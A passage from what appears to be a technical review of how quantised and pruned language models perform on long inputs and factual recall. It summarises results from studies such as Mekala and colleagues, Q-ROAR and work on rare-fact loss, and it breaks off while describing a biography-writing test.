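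A flip count can't replace accuracy either, because it doesn't show whether the changes were good or bad. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on school maths. The magnitude-pruned copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the Wanda-pruned copy gained 4.8. Blagojevich and Sunderland therefore recommend publishing the number of flips next to the accuracy, split into changes from wrong to right, from right to wrong, and from one wrong answer to another.

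## Can compressed models still use long inputs?

Most benchmark questions are no longer than a few hundred tokens. Many models now accept 128,000 tokens at once, about the length of a novel, and people use them to search contracts, source code and books. A compressed model can match the original on short questions but do much worse when the answer is somewhere in a very long text.

In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) made the first broad comparison of quantised models on long inputs. They note that earlier studies of quantisation rarely used more than 2,000 tokens of input.

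### Hidden facts and whole novels

A retrieval test hides a fact (the "needle") in a long text (the "haystack") and asks the model for it. For example, the sentence "The code for Lisbon is 48213" might appear once in 64,000 tokens of other material. When asked about Lisbon (the key), the model has to reply with 48213 (the value). RULER is a standard set of such tests in English. Mekala and colleagues used three of its tasks, with 100 questions per task at each of 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. In the easiest task, the text also contains similar facts about other keys. In another, the values are random strings of 32 characters, so the model can't guess them. The third gives one key several values and asks for all of them.

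ONERULER extends the idea to 26 languages. Half of its questions have one needle and no distractions. The other half have four misleading needles and no correct one, so the right response is to say that the answer isn't there. ONERULER has 50 questions for each combination of task, length and language, which add up to 7,800 of the study's 9,700 examples.

NoCha tests whether a model understands a whole book, which is harder than finding a sentence in one. It has 723 pairs of claims about 46 novels and three story collections. One claim in each pair is true, and the other differs from it in a small but important way. The model reads the whole book, up to 128K tokens, and labels each claim true or false. It scores a point only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly.

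Mekala and colleagues ran these tests on Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion. They compared each BF16 original with five quantised copies: FP8, 8-bit GPTQ, 4-bit GPTQ, 4-bit AWQ and NF4. FP8 rounds both weights and activations, while the other four round only the weights. Most of the copies were publicly available to download. The team used greedy decoding to avoid differences caused by random sampling. 250 of the test examples ask for biographies and short stories.

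### Losses grow with the length of the input

Across all five tasks and five models, the two 8-bit methods each lowered scores by less than 1 percentage point on average. AWQ lowered them by 1.8 points, 4-bit GPTQ by 2.7 and NF4 by 6.9. These averages include the writing tasks, which have short inputs. On the two retrieval tests at 64K and 128K tokens, average losses at 4 bits reached 16 points.

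Mekala and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 27,000 RULER answers. Its coefficients imply the following accuracies, in per cent, for a language model and a task of average difficulty.

| Input length | BF16 | GPTQ, 8-bit | FP8 | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| 64K | 78 | 78 | 77 | 77 | 72 | 64 |
| 128K | 60 | 59 | 55 | 52 | 46 | 32 |

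The fitted losses are a little larger than the plain average losses, which reach 23 points at most, but they follow the same pattern. These copies perform almost equally well at 8K, but at 128K the NF4 copy finds about half as many needles as the original. The 8-bit losses are too small to tell apart from chance at either of the longer lengths.

Averaging scores across input lengths can hide losses on long inputs. According to Mekala and colleagues, the only earlier study to run RULER on quantised models averaged over short and long inputs and concluded that the loss was negligible.

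Some of the growing loss may come from difficulty and not from length itself, because a longer input also makes the task harder for the original model. At 8K the original gets nearly everything right, probably with wide margins that rounding noise seldom overturns. At 128K it misses four needles in ten, so more of its right answers probably have narrow margins. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because NF4 had a smaller effect on the harder RULER tasks, cutting the odds of a right answer by factors of 1.9 and 1.6, compared with 2.5 on the easiest task.

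The results also vary widely between models. On RULER at the two longer lengths, NF4 lowered scores by 30.7 points for Llama-3.1 8B, 29.7 for Qwen-2.5 7B and 15.7 for Qwen-2.5 32B. Four-bit GPTQ lowered them by 21.2 points for Llama-3.1 8B and 10.3 for Qwen-2.5 72B.

The largest contrast is on ONERULER, where Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points under NF4, while Qwen-2.5 72B, a model of almost the same size, gained 0.6. If every task and model counts equally, Llama's drop accounts for about 2.4 points of NF4's 6.9-point average loss.

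Even for a single model, results on one retrieval test don't predict results on another. Among the quantised copies of Llama-3.1 8B, the NF4 copy did best on ONERULER, although it had lost 30.7 points on RULER. This may be partly because some ONERULER questions have no needle, and a copy that more readily replies that the answer isn't there gains points on those questions even if it misses more real needles.

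### Larger losses outside English

On ONERULER, the 4-bit models lost between 2.1 and 4.6 points in English. In the 21 other languages with large Wikipedias, 4-bit GPTQ lost 3.8 points and NF4 lost 14. In the four languages with the smallest Wikipedias (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil), AWQ lost 4.7 points and NF4 lost 8.4. At 8 bits, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.9 across all the groups. Mekala and colleagues conclude that accuracy in other languages can fall up to five times as much as in English.

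The evidence for a general language effect is weaker than that figure suggests. The largest losses come from NF4, where Llama-3.1 70B's 59-point drop alone lowers the five-model average by almost 12 points. Under AWQ and GPTQ, the losses outside English are close to the range for English. The English figures are also less precise because they are based on only 200 questions per model, compared with 4,200 across the 21 other large languages.

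Under NF4, languages with less text online lost fewer points than those with more, perhaps because their scores were lower to begin with. Mekala and colleagues also compared Latin with other scripts. GPTQ did slightly more damage in the other scripts, while NF4 did more in Latin script.

### Why the book test shows so little

Average losses on NoCha were small, but the full-precision models already scored close to chance, so they had little accuracy to lose. They averaged about 30%, and a model that labels both claims in a pair at random gets the pair right 25% of the time.

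Suppose a model knows the answer for a share k of the pairs and guesses the rest. Its score is then

score = k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

A score of 30% gives k = 0.067, so the model can answer about one pair in fifteen without guessing. The score would fall by only 2.5 points if compression halved k, and by 5 if compression reduced k to zero.

The scores are also harder to interpret because all the models labelled claims false more often than true. A model that always chose "false" would score zero, so a change in this bias can raise or lower the score without any change in how well the model understands the book. AWQ strengthened the bias, while the other methods mostly left it unchanged.

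Some individual copies lost a lot on books longer than 75,000 tokens. Qwen-2.5 72B lost 14 points under 4-bit GPTQ and 12 under AWQ. Llama-3.1 70B lost 13 under 8-bit GPTQ, although the same copy lost little on retrieval. These losses are larger than the average model's margin over guessing, so either these models started well above 30% or their labels shifted further towards one side. On shorter books, some scores rose and others fell, and four of the five quantised copies of Llama-3.1 8B scored higher than the original. These gains are probably noise, because the scores are so close to guessing.

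### Later tests of quantised weights

Few studies from 2026 test weight-quantised models on long inputs, and most of those are by developers comparing their own method with existing ones. *AlignQuant* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Its method divides each weight matrix into small square tiles and stores 60% of them in 4 bits and the rest in 8. The paper compares this method with ordinary 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ on nine sets of questions from LV-Eval, a benchmark of long English and Chinese documents. The table shows the average score over the nine sets, out of 100.

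| Model | Length | BF16 | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16K | 25.0 | 22.9 | 23.3 |
| | 64K | 22.9 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16K | 17.4 | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| | 64K | 16.7 | 15.5 | 16.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 16K | 32.2 | 32.7 | 32.1 |
| | 64K | 31.0 | 30.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16K | 16.5 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| | 64K | 15.1 | 9.0 | 9.7 |

Ministral-3-8B's score barely changed at 16K or 64K tokens. Qwen3-14B, the largest of the four models, lost about a tenth of its score at 16K and more than a third at 64K. On one set of questions about short passages within long documents, its score at 64K fell from 20.3 to 8.4 under GPTQ. Under the same method, its score on MMLU, which uses short inputs, fell by only one point, from 80.7% to 79.7%.

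The paper's results on HellaSwag, a short test of common sense, call for some caution. The GPTQ and AWQ copies of all four models score about 20 points below the originals, while a simpler 4-bit version loses at most about three. Such a uniform gap suggests a difference in scoring. That difference probably doesn't explain the long-input result, because the simpler 4-bit version of Qwen3-14B also fell to an average of 9.1 at 64K.

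Zhang and colleagues also tested which weights need the extra precision. When they gave 8 bits to the 40% of tiles that their method rated most sensitive, Qwen3-14B averaged 14.2 at 64K, close to the original's 15.1. When they picked the same number of tiles at random, it averaged 10.0. Much of the damage at long lengths therefore comes from rounding particular parts of the weight matrices, and the average number of bits predicts the damage poorly.

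Their retrieval results with Llama-3.2-3B resemble those on RULER. In the retrieval test, the model reads a list of numbered lines and has to return the value from one of them. The copies performed alike on short lists. At 51,000 tokens, the original found 48% of the values and the AWQ copy found 31%.

In the companion paper *TileQuant*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept a fifth of the same model's tiles at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 8 bits. This version scored higher than the original in 26 of 27 combinations of question set and length on LV-Eval, which fits the earlier finding that 8-bit copies hold up well.

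Lower precision does not always harm retrieval. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) covers Qwen3.8-27B with both weights and activations in NVFP4. The model combines attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. The compressed model still found every needle at 64K tokens, and some of its outputs of about 14,500 tokens matched the original model's exactly. The tests did not extend to 128K or beyond.

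*PagedWeight* (2026) reports a gradual decline in an older and smaller mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. The original averaged 17.0% over three long-document tasks. Copies compressed with an existing method averaged 17.0% at 6 bits, 15.4% at 5, 14.7% at 4 and 12.2% at 3. Most of the loss at 4 bits came from questions about stories, where the score fell from 11.9% to 7.2%. Scores for meeting summaries changed by less than a point. A summary can draw on many parts of a text, so it may depend less on finding a particular passage.

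### How a model keeps track of position

Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in the position encoding may build up over long inputs. Two papers on a method called Q-ROAR develop a more specific explanation, which starts from how attention works:

1. An attention layer multiplies the current token's vector by a matrix to get a query, q. It multiplies each earlier token's vector by another matrix to get a key, k.
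2. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, which gives each earlier token a score.
3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function and collects information from the earlier tokens in those proportions.

These dot products take no account of where the tokens stand. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current models use, adds that information by rotating the queries and keys. It splits each vector of d numbers into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane and turns it through an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed speed:

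ω(i) = 10,000^(−2i / d), for i = 0, 1, ..., d/2 − 1

For a query at position m and a key at position n, the score becomes

score = Σ r(i) × cos(ω(i) × (m − n) + a(i))

Here r(i) is the product of the two pairs' lengths, and a(i) is the angle between them before the rotation. The tokens' positions affect the score only through the distance m − n, so moving both tokens by the same amount leaves the score unchanged.

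The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and completes a circle about every six tokens, which helps the model tell close neighbours apart. The slowest pair turns by about 0.0001 radians per token and takes about 60,000 tokens to complete one. In a model trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair never turns by more than about 0.4 radians. At 32,768 tokens it would turn by about 3.3 radians, more than half a circle, and training never covered angles that large for this pair.

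Developers can avoid unfamiliar angles by stretching the encoding. The simplest way is to divide every position by the same factor. With a factor of 8, position 32,768 becomes 4,096, which is within the range the model was trained on. But neighbouring tokens are then only an eighth of a radian apart in the fastest pair, so they are harder to distinguish. A more careful method, YaRN, leaves the fast pairs unchanged, slows the slow ones by the full factor and slows those in between by less.

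### How stretching may add to rounding error

Quantisation changes the query matrix from W to W + E, where E is the rounding error. A token with vector h then gets a query that is wrong by Eh. The rotation that encodes position does not change a vector's length, so for the same h this error is just as large at position 100,000 as at position 100.

The error in the attention score can still grow. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM*, give an upper limit for it:

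|error in score| ≤ ‖e(q)‖ × ‖k‖ + ‖e(k)‖ × ‖q‖ + ‖e(q)‖ × ‖e(k)‖

Here e(q) and e(k) are the errors in the query and the key. According to Qiao and colleagues, stretching makes the largest values in h more extreme on long inputs. The same E then multiplies larger numbers, so both errors grow. The fast pairs also rotate many times over a long text, which makes scores between distant tokens less stable.

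Two more effects arise only when the software also rounds activations. First, the grid for activations is usually based on short texts, so larger values in long texts can fall outside it. Second, rotation can move values off the grid points. On a grid with a step of 1, the point (1, 0) needs no rounding, but after a 45-degree turn it becomes (0.71, 0.71), which rounds to (1, 1).

The main experiments used YaRN to extend Llama-2-7B's context window beyond 4,096 tokens without further training. The table shows perplexity on Proof-Pile, a collection of mathematical texts. Only the weights are quantised to 4 bits, and the percentages give the increase in perplexity over the 16-bit model.

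| Length | Stretch factor | 16-bit | AWQ | Round-to-nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 8 | 2.44 | 2.48 (+2%) | 2.52 (+3%) |
| 32K | 32 | 4.26 | 5.46 (+28%) | 6.25 (+47%) |
| 64K | 32 | 4.07 | 5.41 (+33%) | 6.19 (+52%) |
| 128K | 32 | 5.39 | 8.70 (+62%) | 9.96 (+85%) |

The gap widens sharply between 16K and 32K, where the stretch factor also rises from 8 to 32. With the factor unchanged, the gap grows little from 32K to 64K, then sharply again at 128K. Strong stretching may therefore cause part of the harm, but length matters too, and the table has no results for different factors at the same length. *Q-ROAR* (Qiao and Huang, 2026), the shorter paper, includes a comparison without stretching, in which the quantised copies were only modestly worse than the original.

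Q-ROAR, the proposed remedy, is a further test of the explanation. It groups the rotary pairs by speed and multiplies the query and key weights in each group by a factor chosen using ten long documents. At 128K, it reduced the AWQ copy's perplexity from 8.70 to 7.87, closing about a quarter of the gap to the 16-bit model. On government reports at 32K, the repaired 4-bit copy had a perplexity of 5.83, better than the 16-bit model's 6.07. Removing rounding error could at best make the copy match the original, so the new factors must also correct some of the harm that stretching does by itself.

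Another result in the longer paper points the other way. On five short question sets, Llama-2-7B averaged 71.0% at 16 bits and 66.7% under AWQ before stretching, and 65.7% and 65.3% after it. Stretching lowered both scores but narrowed the gap between them from 4.3 points to 0.4, so any extra harm from combining stretching with rounding error doesn't show up on short inputs.

### What stretching leaves unexplained

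Stretching the context window can't explain the largest contrast that Mekala and colleagues found. They used YaRN to run the Qwen-2.5 models beyond 32K tokens, whereas the Llama-3.1 models needed no extension. If stretching were the main cause, Qwen-2.5 72B's ONERULER score should have dropped more than Llama-3.1 70B's. Instead, the Qwen score didn't drop, while the Llama score fell sharply.

Qwen3-14B fits the explanation better. It lost the most in the *AlignQuant* tests and was the only one of the four models that ran with YaRN. But its score under GPTQ fell by about 14% at 32K and 40% at 64K, and it used YaRN at both lengths, so YaRN doesn't by itself explain the larger drop at 64K. With only one such model, we also can't separate the effect of stretching from the effects of the model's other characteristics.

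Many methods rotate activations before rounding them, to spread outliers over several dimensions. To test whether this rotation should keep the rotary pairs separate, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Variance Optimality Is Not Enough*, compared a rotation that mixes numbers only within each pair with one that mixes all the numbers in an attention head. They tested three Llama models and Mistral-7B with weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits. Rotating only within pairs gave higher perplexity on all four models, by 0.05 to 1.33 on short texts, and was also worse at every longer length tested, up to 128K tokens.

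Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the software sets the step of the grid, which depends on the range of values across many pairs. Spreading one outlier over the whole head therefore shrinks the step more than sharing it between two numbers. In this setting, outliers matter more than alignment with the rotary pairs. But the experiment tested the rounding of keys, so it doesn't rule out the Q-ROAR account of errors in the weights.

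Long inputs could also magnify an error without any stretching. If the needle has an attention score of 11 and every other token has a score of 0, the needle gets 88% of the attention among 8,000 other tokens. Among 128,000, it gets only 32%, because the small weights of the other tokens add up. If rounding lowers the needle's score to 10.5, its share falls from 88% to 82% in the short text and from 32% to 22% in the long one. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a fixed error in a score can matter more as the text grows.

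### Compressing the stored context

Engineers can quantise the KV cache, the store of keys and values that a model keeps for every token it has read, separately from the weights. The weights take up the same memory however long the text is, but the cache grows with every token, so engineers often compress the cache for long inputs and may leave the weights at 16 bits. Compressing the cache can also damage retrieval, and more so at greater lengths. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D-Quant*, tested caches of about 2 bits per value on RULER. With a 16-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.7% at 4K and 76.4% at 128K. With a cache compressed by an older method, KIVI, it scored 87.2% and 51.9%, so the loss grew from 8.5 points to 24.5. D-Quant gives common values shorter codes than rare ones, which leaves room for a finer grid in the same memory. With this method, the model scored 95.6% and 74.7%.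 *WUSH-KV* (2026) describes a similar decline in Qwen3-8B, whose 2-bit cache stayed close to the original at 4K and 8K but did worse as the text grew. Readers therefore need to know whether "4-bit" or "2-bit" refers to the weights or the cache to interpret a report that such a model fails on long inputs.

### Pruned models and long documents

Tests of pruned models on long documents are even rarer. Researchers have mostly used short passages, and *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) reports that heavily pruned models can still extract answers from these.

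*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) is an exception. It compares ways of removing whole components from three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Llama-3.1-8B's score for summaries of government reports fell from 0.302 to 0.191 with a structured version of Wanda and to 0.098 with magnitude pruning. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, its score fell from 0.108 to 0.087 with Wanda and to 0.043 with magnitude pruning. The paper's own method removes parts that mostly attend to the marker at the start of the text. It left the score for questions about research papers unchanged at 0.134, but the score for summaries still fell to 0.237.

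Losses this large at such a modest pruning ratio suggest that long documents are hard for pruned models. But the unpruned models already scored close to 0.1 on both sets of questions, which leaves little room to measure a decline, as with NoCha. The comparison also gives one score per task instead of one per input length, so it can't show whether pruned models get worse as the input grows.

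## Which facts do compressed models lose?

In tests on long documents, the model can find the answer in the text, but without a document it has to produce the answer from its weights alone. Compression changes those weights, so a compressed model might lose facts while still answering questions about a document as well as before.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, by Jin, Clement and colleagues, was the first paper to cleanly separate pruned language models' ability to recall facts from their ability to use information in the prompt. Its closed-book test gives the model only a question, such as who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*, and the model has to recall Jack Higgins. The open-book test adds a passage that names Higgins, so the model could either copy the name or recall it. The overriding test rules out recall by using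 a passage that names a made-up author and counting only that name as correct. A model that answers from memory gets the question wrong.

The closed-book questions came from two public sets, TriviaQA (7,993 questions) and WebQuestions (2,032). The open-book test used 881 TriviaQA questions with short enough passages and 7,700 Google searches from Natural Questions. Another 7,700 questions, with false passages, came from DisentQA. The models used greedy decoding, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the correct one exactly.

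Another test required the model to work out a rule from examples instead of recalling facts. Each prompt showed 32 labelled lists of four whole numbers and asked for the label of a new list. The rule that set the labels was a linear formula, a small neural network or a decision tree.

Jin and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune two OPT models and two LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights, without retraining. They looked for the highest sparsity at which average accuracy fell by no more than 5% of its original value, for example from 60% to 57%. They repeated some of the tests with Wanda, and with SparseGPT on two versions of Pythia-12B.

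| Test | Source of the answer | SparseGPT | Wanda | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | weights | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | weights | 40% | – | – |
| TriviaQA, open-book | passage or weights | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Natural Questions, open-book | passage or weights | 60% | – | – |
| DisentQA, overriding | passage | 70% | – | – |
| Linear rule | examples | 60% | 50% | 50% |
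| Small neural network | examples | 60% | – | – |
| Decision tree | examples | 70% | – | – |

The order is the same in every column, but the gap between closed-book and open-book TriviaQA shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10 with Wanda and with Pythia. Some pruned models improved when the answer was in the passage. OPT-30B's accuracy on the overriding test rose by as much as 9.7%.

Compression might hurt closed-book questions first simply because they are harder. The team tested this explanation on the hidden rules by lengthening the lists from four numbers to eight, and the models still tolerated 80% sparsity on the linear rule. They didn't run a similar test on the question sets, so difficulty may explain part of the gap there.

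Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same pattern. Among the OPT models, which were all trained on the same amount of text, replacing the 30-billion-weight model with the 13-billion one lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%. On open-book questions, even the 6.7-billion-weight model stayed within 5% of the 30-billion one. This suggests that recall depends on how many weights a model has, whether it was pruned or trained at a smaller size. Jin and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that each independent fact needs its own share of the weights, whereas one small set of weights can handle many kinds of learning from examples.

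They also pruned the attention and MLP layers of LLaMA-13B separately. On TriviaQA, removing 60% of the MLP weights reduced accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. On the linear rule, the two did similar damage. But this model's MLP layers hold about twice as many weights as its attention layers, so removing the same percentage removes about twice as many weights.

These thresholds may not apply to current models. OPT and LLaMA could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the open-book results don't cover long documents. The two LLaMA models were also trained on only 42 and 77 tokens per weight, compared with nearly 2,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. A model with more training may have fewer redundant weights.

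### Later work on pruned models

Later studies also found that pruning harms some abilities more than others, but they don't separate facts from reading as cleanly. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, removed whole neurons from the MLP layers of Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K fell as more neurons were removed, while scores on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, held up. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 10.4% to 15.2% when the smaller model lost 40% of its MLP neurons, and from 9.4% to 13.1% when the larger one lost 10%.

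This only partly supports the earlier result. Even after the gains, both models failed more than five in six IFEval prompts. The pattern also depends on choosing neurons by the range of their incoming weights. Three other selection rules ruined the smaller model at 10% pruning. Martra counts GSM8K as a test of stored knowledge, but its questions supply the numbers, and the model mainly has to calculate. The fall in GSM8K scores is therefore evidence against the idea that pruned models lose facts and keep everything else.

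*Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) fits curves to the decline in performance as pruning increases. The decay exponent is about 0.22 for reasoning tasks and 0.73 for language modelling, and a larger exponent means a faster decline. This confirms that pruning harms some abilities more than others, but the paper's task groups don't isolate factual recall.

In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations instead of its answers. The statements covered subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. After Wanda had removed half the weights, the classifier was less accurate on every set of statements. At 65% sparsity, true and false statements became much harder to separate. Pruning therefore also weakens the internal signals that distinguish true statements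 from false ones, although the experiment doesn't measure how many facts the model can still recall.

### Recall after rounding the weights

*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of quantised weights and factual recall. It tested three models on 9,696 questions about 26 relations, such as a country's capital, a company's chief executive or a person's mother. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

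| Model | 16-bit | bitsandbytes, 8-bit | GPTQ, 8-bit | bitsandbytes, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 70.6 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.6 | 77.0 | – | 72.2 | 71.8 | 71.4 |

The 8-bit models lost at most 0.7 points, while all but one of the 4-bit copies lost between 2.5 and 6.2 points. These figures count the Llama GPTQ result as 4-bit. The paper labels it 8-bit, but its list of models includes only a 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama.

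Wang and colleagues describe the overall losses as modest, but the GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B was the exception, losing 48 points. Its score for naming chief executives fell from 58% to 2%. In their second experiment, however, the 4-bit GPTQ copy of this model did nearly as well as the original on one kind of factual question and better on another. The low scores are therefore more likely due to a problem with the first test run than to a widespread loss of facts.

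Wang and colleagues also conclude that smaller models in a family lose more, but the table barely supports this. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, the 7-billion-weight Qwen lost 2.5 points and the 14-billion-weight one lost 2.8. With AWQ, the smaller model lost 2.7 points and the larger lost 2.5.

The differences between relations are larger. The 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of Qwen2.5-7B still named every capital correctly, but its score for people's mothers fell from 39% to 32%, and for chief executives from 49% to 39%. In the 14-billion-weight model, the score for mothers fell from 59% to 49%. Scores tended to fall most for relations on which the original made many mistakes. Exceptions included the evolution of Pokémon characters, where the smaller model's score fell from 100% to 89%.

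To find where the damage occurs, Wang and colleagues measured how much each neuron raises the log-probability of the correct answer. After quantisation, these contributions fell most in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3-8B, they fell in the middle and later layers but rose in the final ones. Errors from earlier layers carry into later ones, so a weaker contribution in the late layers doesn't prove that rounding those layers caused the loss.

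The second experiment used questions that require two facts, such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" The model first has to identify Stevie Wonder, then recall his mother's name. Quantisation mostly harmed the first step. In the AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on that step fell from 35.2% to 24.7%.

Some scores went up, including those on the two-step questions, where the GPTQ copy of Llama-3-8B answered 20.9% correctly and the original 4.5%. The original seems to have handled these prompts badly, since its accuracy on the first step alone was only 7.8%, compared with 77.6% in the other test. Wang and colleagues suggest that quantisation noise can sometimes help recall, but rounding is unlikely to more than quadruple a score.

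### Are facts more fragile than reasoning?

For quantisation, facts don't clearly go first. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, compared 293 GPTQ settings on Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. They sorted 14 benchmarks into memorisation, application of knowledge, and reasoning, and fitted a formula to each group:

−ln(A) = c × N^α × (log₂ B)^β × (log₂ C)^γ × G^δ

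Here N is the number of weights in the model, B the number of bits, C the number of calibration texts and G the number of weights that share a scale. A is accuracy corrected for guessing:

A = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Reasoning depended most on the number of bits and the group size, while memorisation was particularly sensitive to the amount of calibration data. A small sample may contain too few facts for GPTQ to preserve the ones left out.

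The formula for 3-bit models, averaged over all the benchmarks, predicts that a model with a corrected accuracy of 50% using 8 calibration texts would reach 54% with 1,024. A model at 50% with 1,024 weights per scale would reach 63% with 32. Using more calibration texts doesn't make the model larger, and using fewer weights per scale adds only the extra scales.

Studies seem to disagree about which ability suffers first partly because they classify benchmarks differently. Zhou and colleagues count GSM8K as a reasoning benchmark, whereas Martra counts it as a knowledge benchmark. A GSM8K maths solution also requires many correct tokens in a row, while a factual answer may need only a few. A small error rate per token can therefore do more harm in a maths solution, even if compression damages individual facts more easily.

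### Larger losses with 4-bit activations

Sathyanarayanan and Xu found larger losses of facts when they rounded activations to 4 bits. They tested four models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights and rotated the activations before rounding them. For each model, they chose the clipping ratio that gave the lowest perplexity. Each model answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from NQ-Open, the closed-book form of Natural Questions. A third set, CoQA, includes a short passage that contains the answers.

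The table shows changes relative to the full-precision model. For Qwen3-4B, it gives results for the better of two rotations. The models in the last two columns also use 4-bit GPTQ weights.

| Model | Perplexity | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | CoQA | Perplexity, W4A4 | TriviaQA, W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +7% | −10% | −15% | −3% | +12% | −24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +16% | −17% | −22% | −4% | +20% | −26% |
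| Qwen3-4B | +10% | −13% | −23% | −1% | +13% | −19% |
| Gemma-2-2B | +6% | −14% | −11% | −1% | +9% | −17% |

When only activations were rounded, perplexity rose by 6 to 16%. Accuracy fell by 10 to 23% on the two closed-book sets, but by at most 4% on CoQA, where the model answers from a short passage. Rounding activations, like pruning, thus harms closed-book answers more.

Multiple-choice scores made the damage look smaller, and much of the difference arises because models can guess some answers correctly. Llama-3.2-3B's score on MMLU fell from 56.5% to 53.6%, a relative loss of 5%, which is half its loss on TriviaQA. A model can get 25% on MMLU by guessing, and after correction for this, the loss is 9%, almost the same as on TriviaQA. The same correction raises Gemma-2-2B's loss on MMLU from 6% to 12%, compared with 14% on TriviaQA.

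These losses are larger than the modest ones Wang and colleagues report, and much of the gap comes from rounding the activations, since Wang and colleagues rounded only the weights. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, 4-bit activations alone lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 5.9 to 7.5 points. Adding 4-bit weights lowered it by a further 7.4 points in Llama-3.2-3B, 3.5 in Qwen3-1.7B, 2.6 in Qwen3-4B and 1.8 in Gemma-2-2B, which is close to the 2.5 to 6.2 points lost with 4-bit weights in Wang and colleagues' study.

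That may not explain the whole difference. Sathyanarayanan and Xu did not test factual recall with 4-bit weights alone, and rounding the weights may affect recall by a different amount when the activations are still precise. Their models were also smaller, and their trivia questions were harder than questions about capitals and currencies. The 18% relative loss in Qwen2.5-7B on facts about who people's mothers are shows that weight rounding can also do substantial damage to some kinds of fact.

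### Rare facts go first

At its best 4-bit setting, each of the four models went from right to wrong on 139 to 164 of the 2,000 questions, and from wrong to right on only 44 to 58. On multiple-choice tests, the two kinds of change nearly cancel out. Sathyanarayanan and Xu take the larger number of losses on the 2,000 questions as a sign that quantisation removes knowledge and doesn't just make answers noisier.

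The imbalance alone is weak evidence for this, because random noise would also cause more losses than gains. In open generation there are no listed options to choose from, so a wrong answer that changes usually becomes another wrong answer. Better evidence is that different quantisation settings of the same model lost many of the same questions, with an overlap 1.1 to 2.6 times what chance would produce.

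The lost facts were mostly ones that few models could recall. For each question a model got right, Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted how many of the other three full-precision models also got it right. After quantisation, the models lost 43 to 51% of the correct answers that no other model had given. Three of them lost only 6 to 9% of the answers that all the others had given, so they lost rare facts six to eight times as often as widely known ones. The fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 19% of the widely known facts.

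A statistical model of the losses gives a similar result. Each additional language model that knew the answer multiplied the odds of losing it by 0.46. If a fact that no other model knows has a 47% chance of being lost (odds of 0.89), then a fact that all three others know has odds of 0.89 × 0.46³, or about 0.09, which is a chance of 8%.

Quantisation may remove more of the rare answers because they had lower probability to begin with. To check, Sathyanarayanan and Xu grouped questions by the probability the original model gave to the correct answer. Within these groups, quantisation still lost 38 to 56% of the answers no other model got right, compared with 9 to 12% of those all the others got right. They conclude that the model stores widely known facts more robustly. But two correct answers with the same probability can have different margins over the best wrong answer, so the check doesn't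 rule out narrow margins as the cause.

The number of other models that answer correctly is also only a rough measure of a fact's rarity, since it doesn't show how often the fact appears in the training text. Some answers that only one model gets right may be lucky guesses, which any change to the model could overturn. And a wrong answer after compression doesn't prove that the fact is gone from the weights, because the model may still produce it when prompted differently.

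### Biographies with nothing to check

In the long-input study, Mekala and colleagues also asked their models to write biographies of 100 people, from very obscure to very famous. Software extracted the factual claims from each biography and checked them against Google search results. A biography scores higher for making correct claims and for making enough of them, and it scores zero if it has no verifiable claims.

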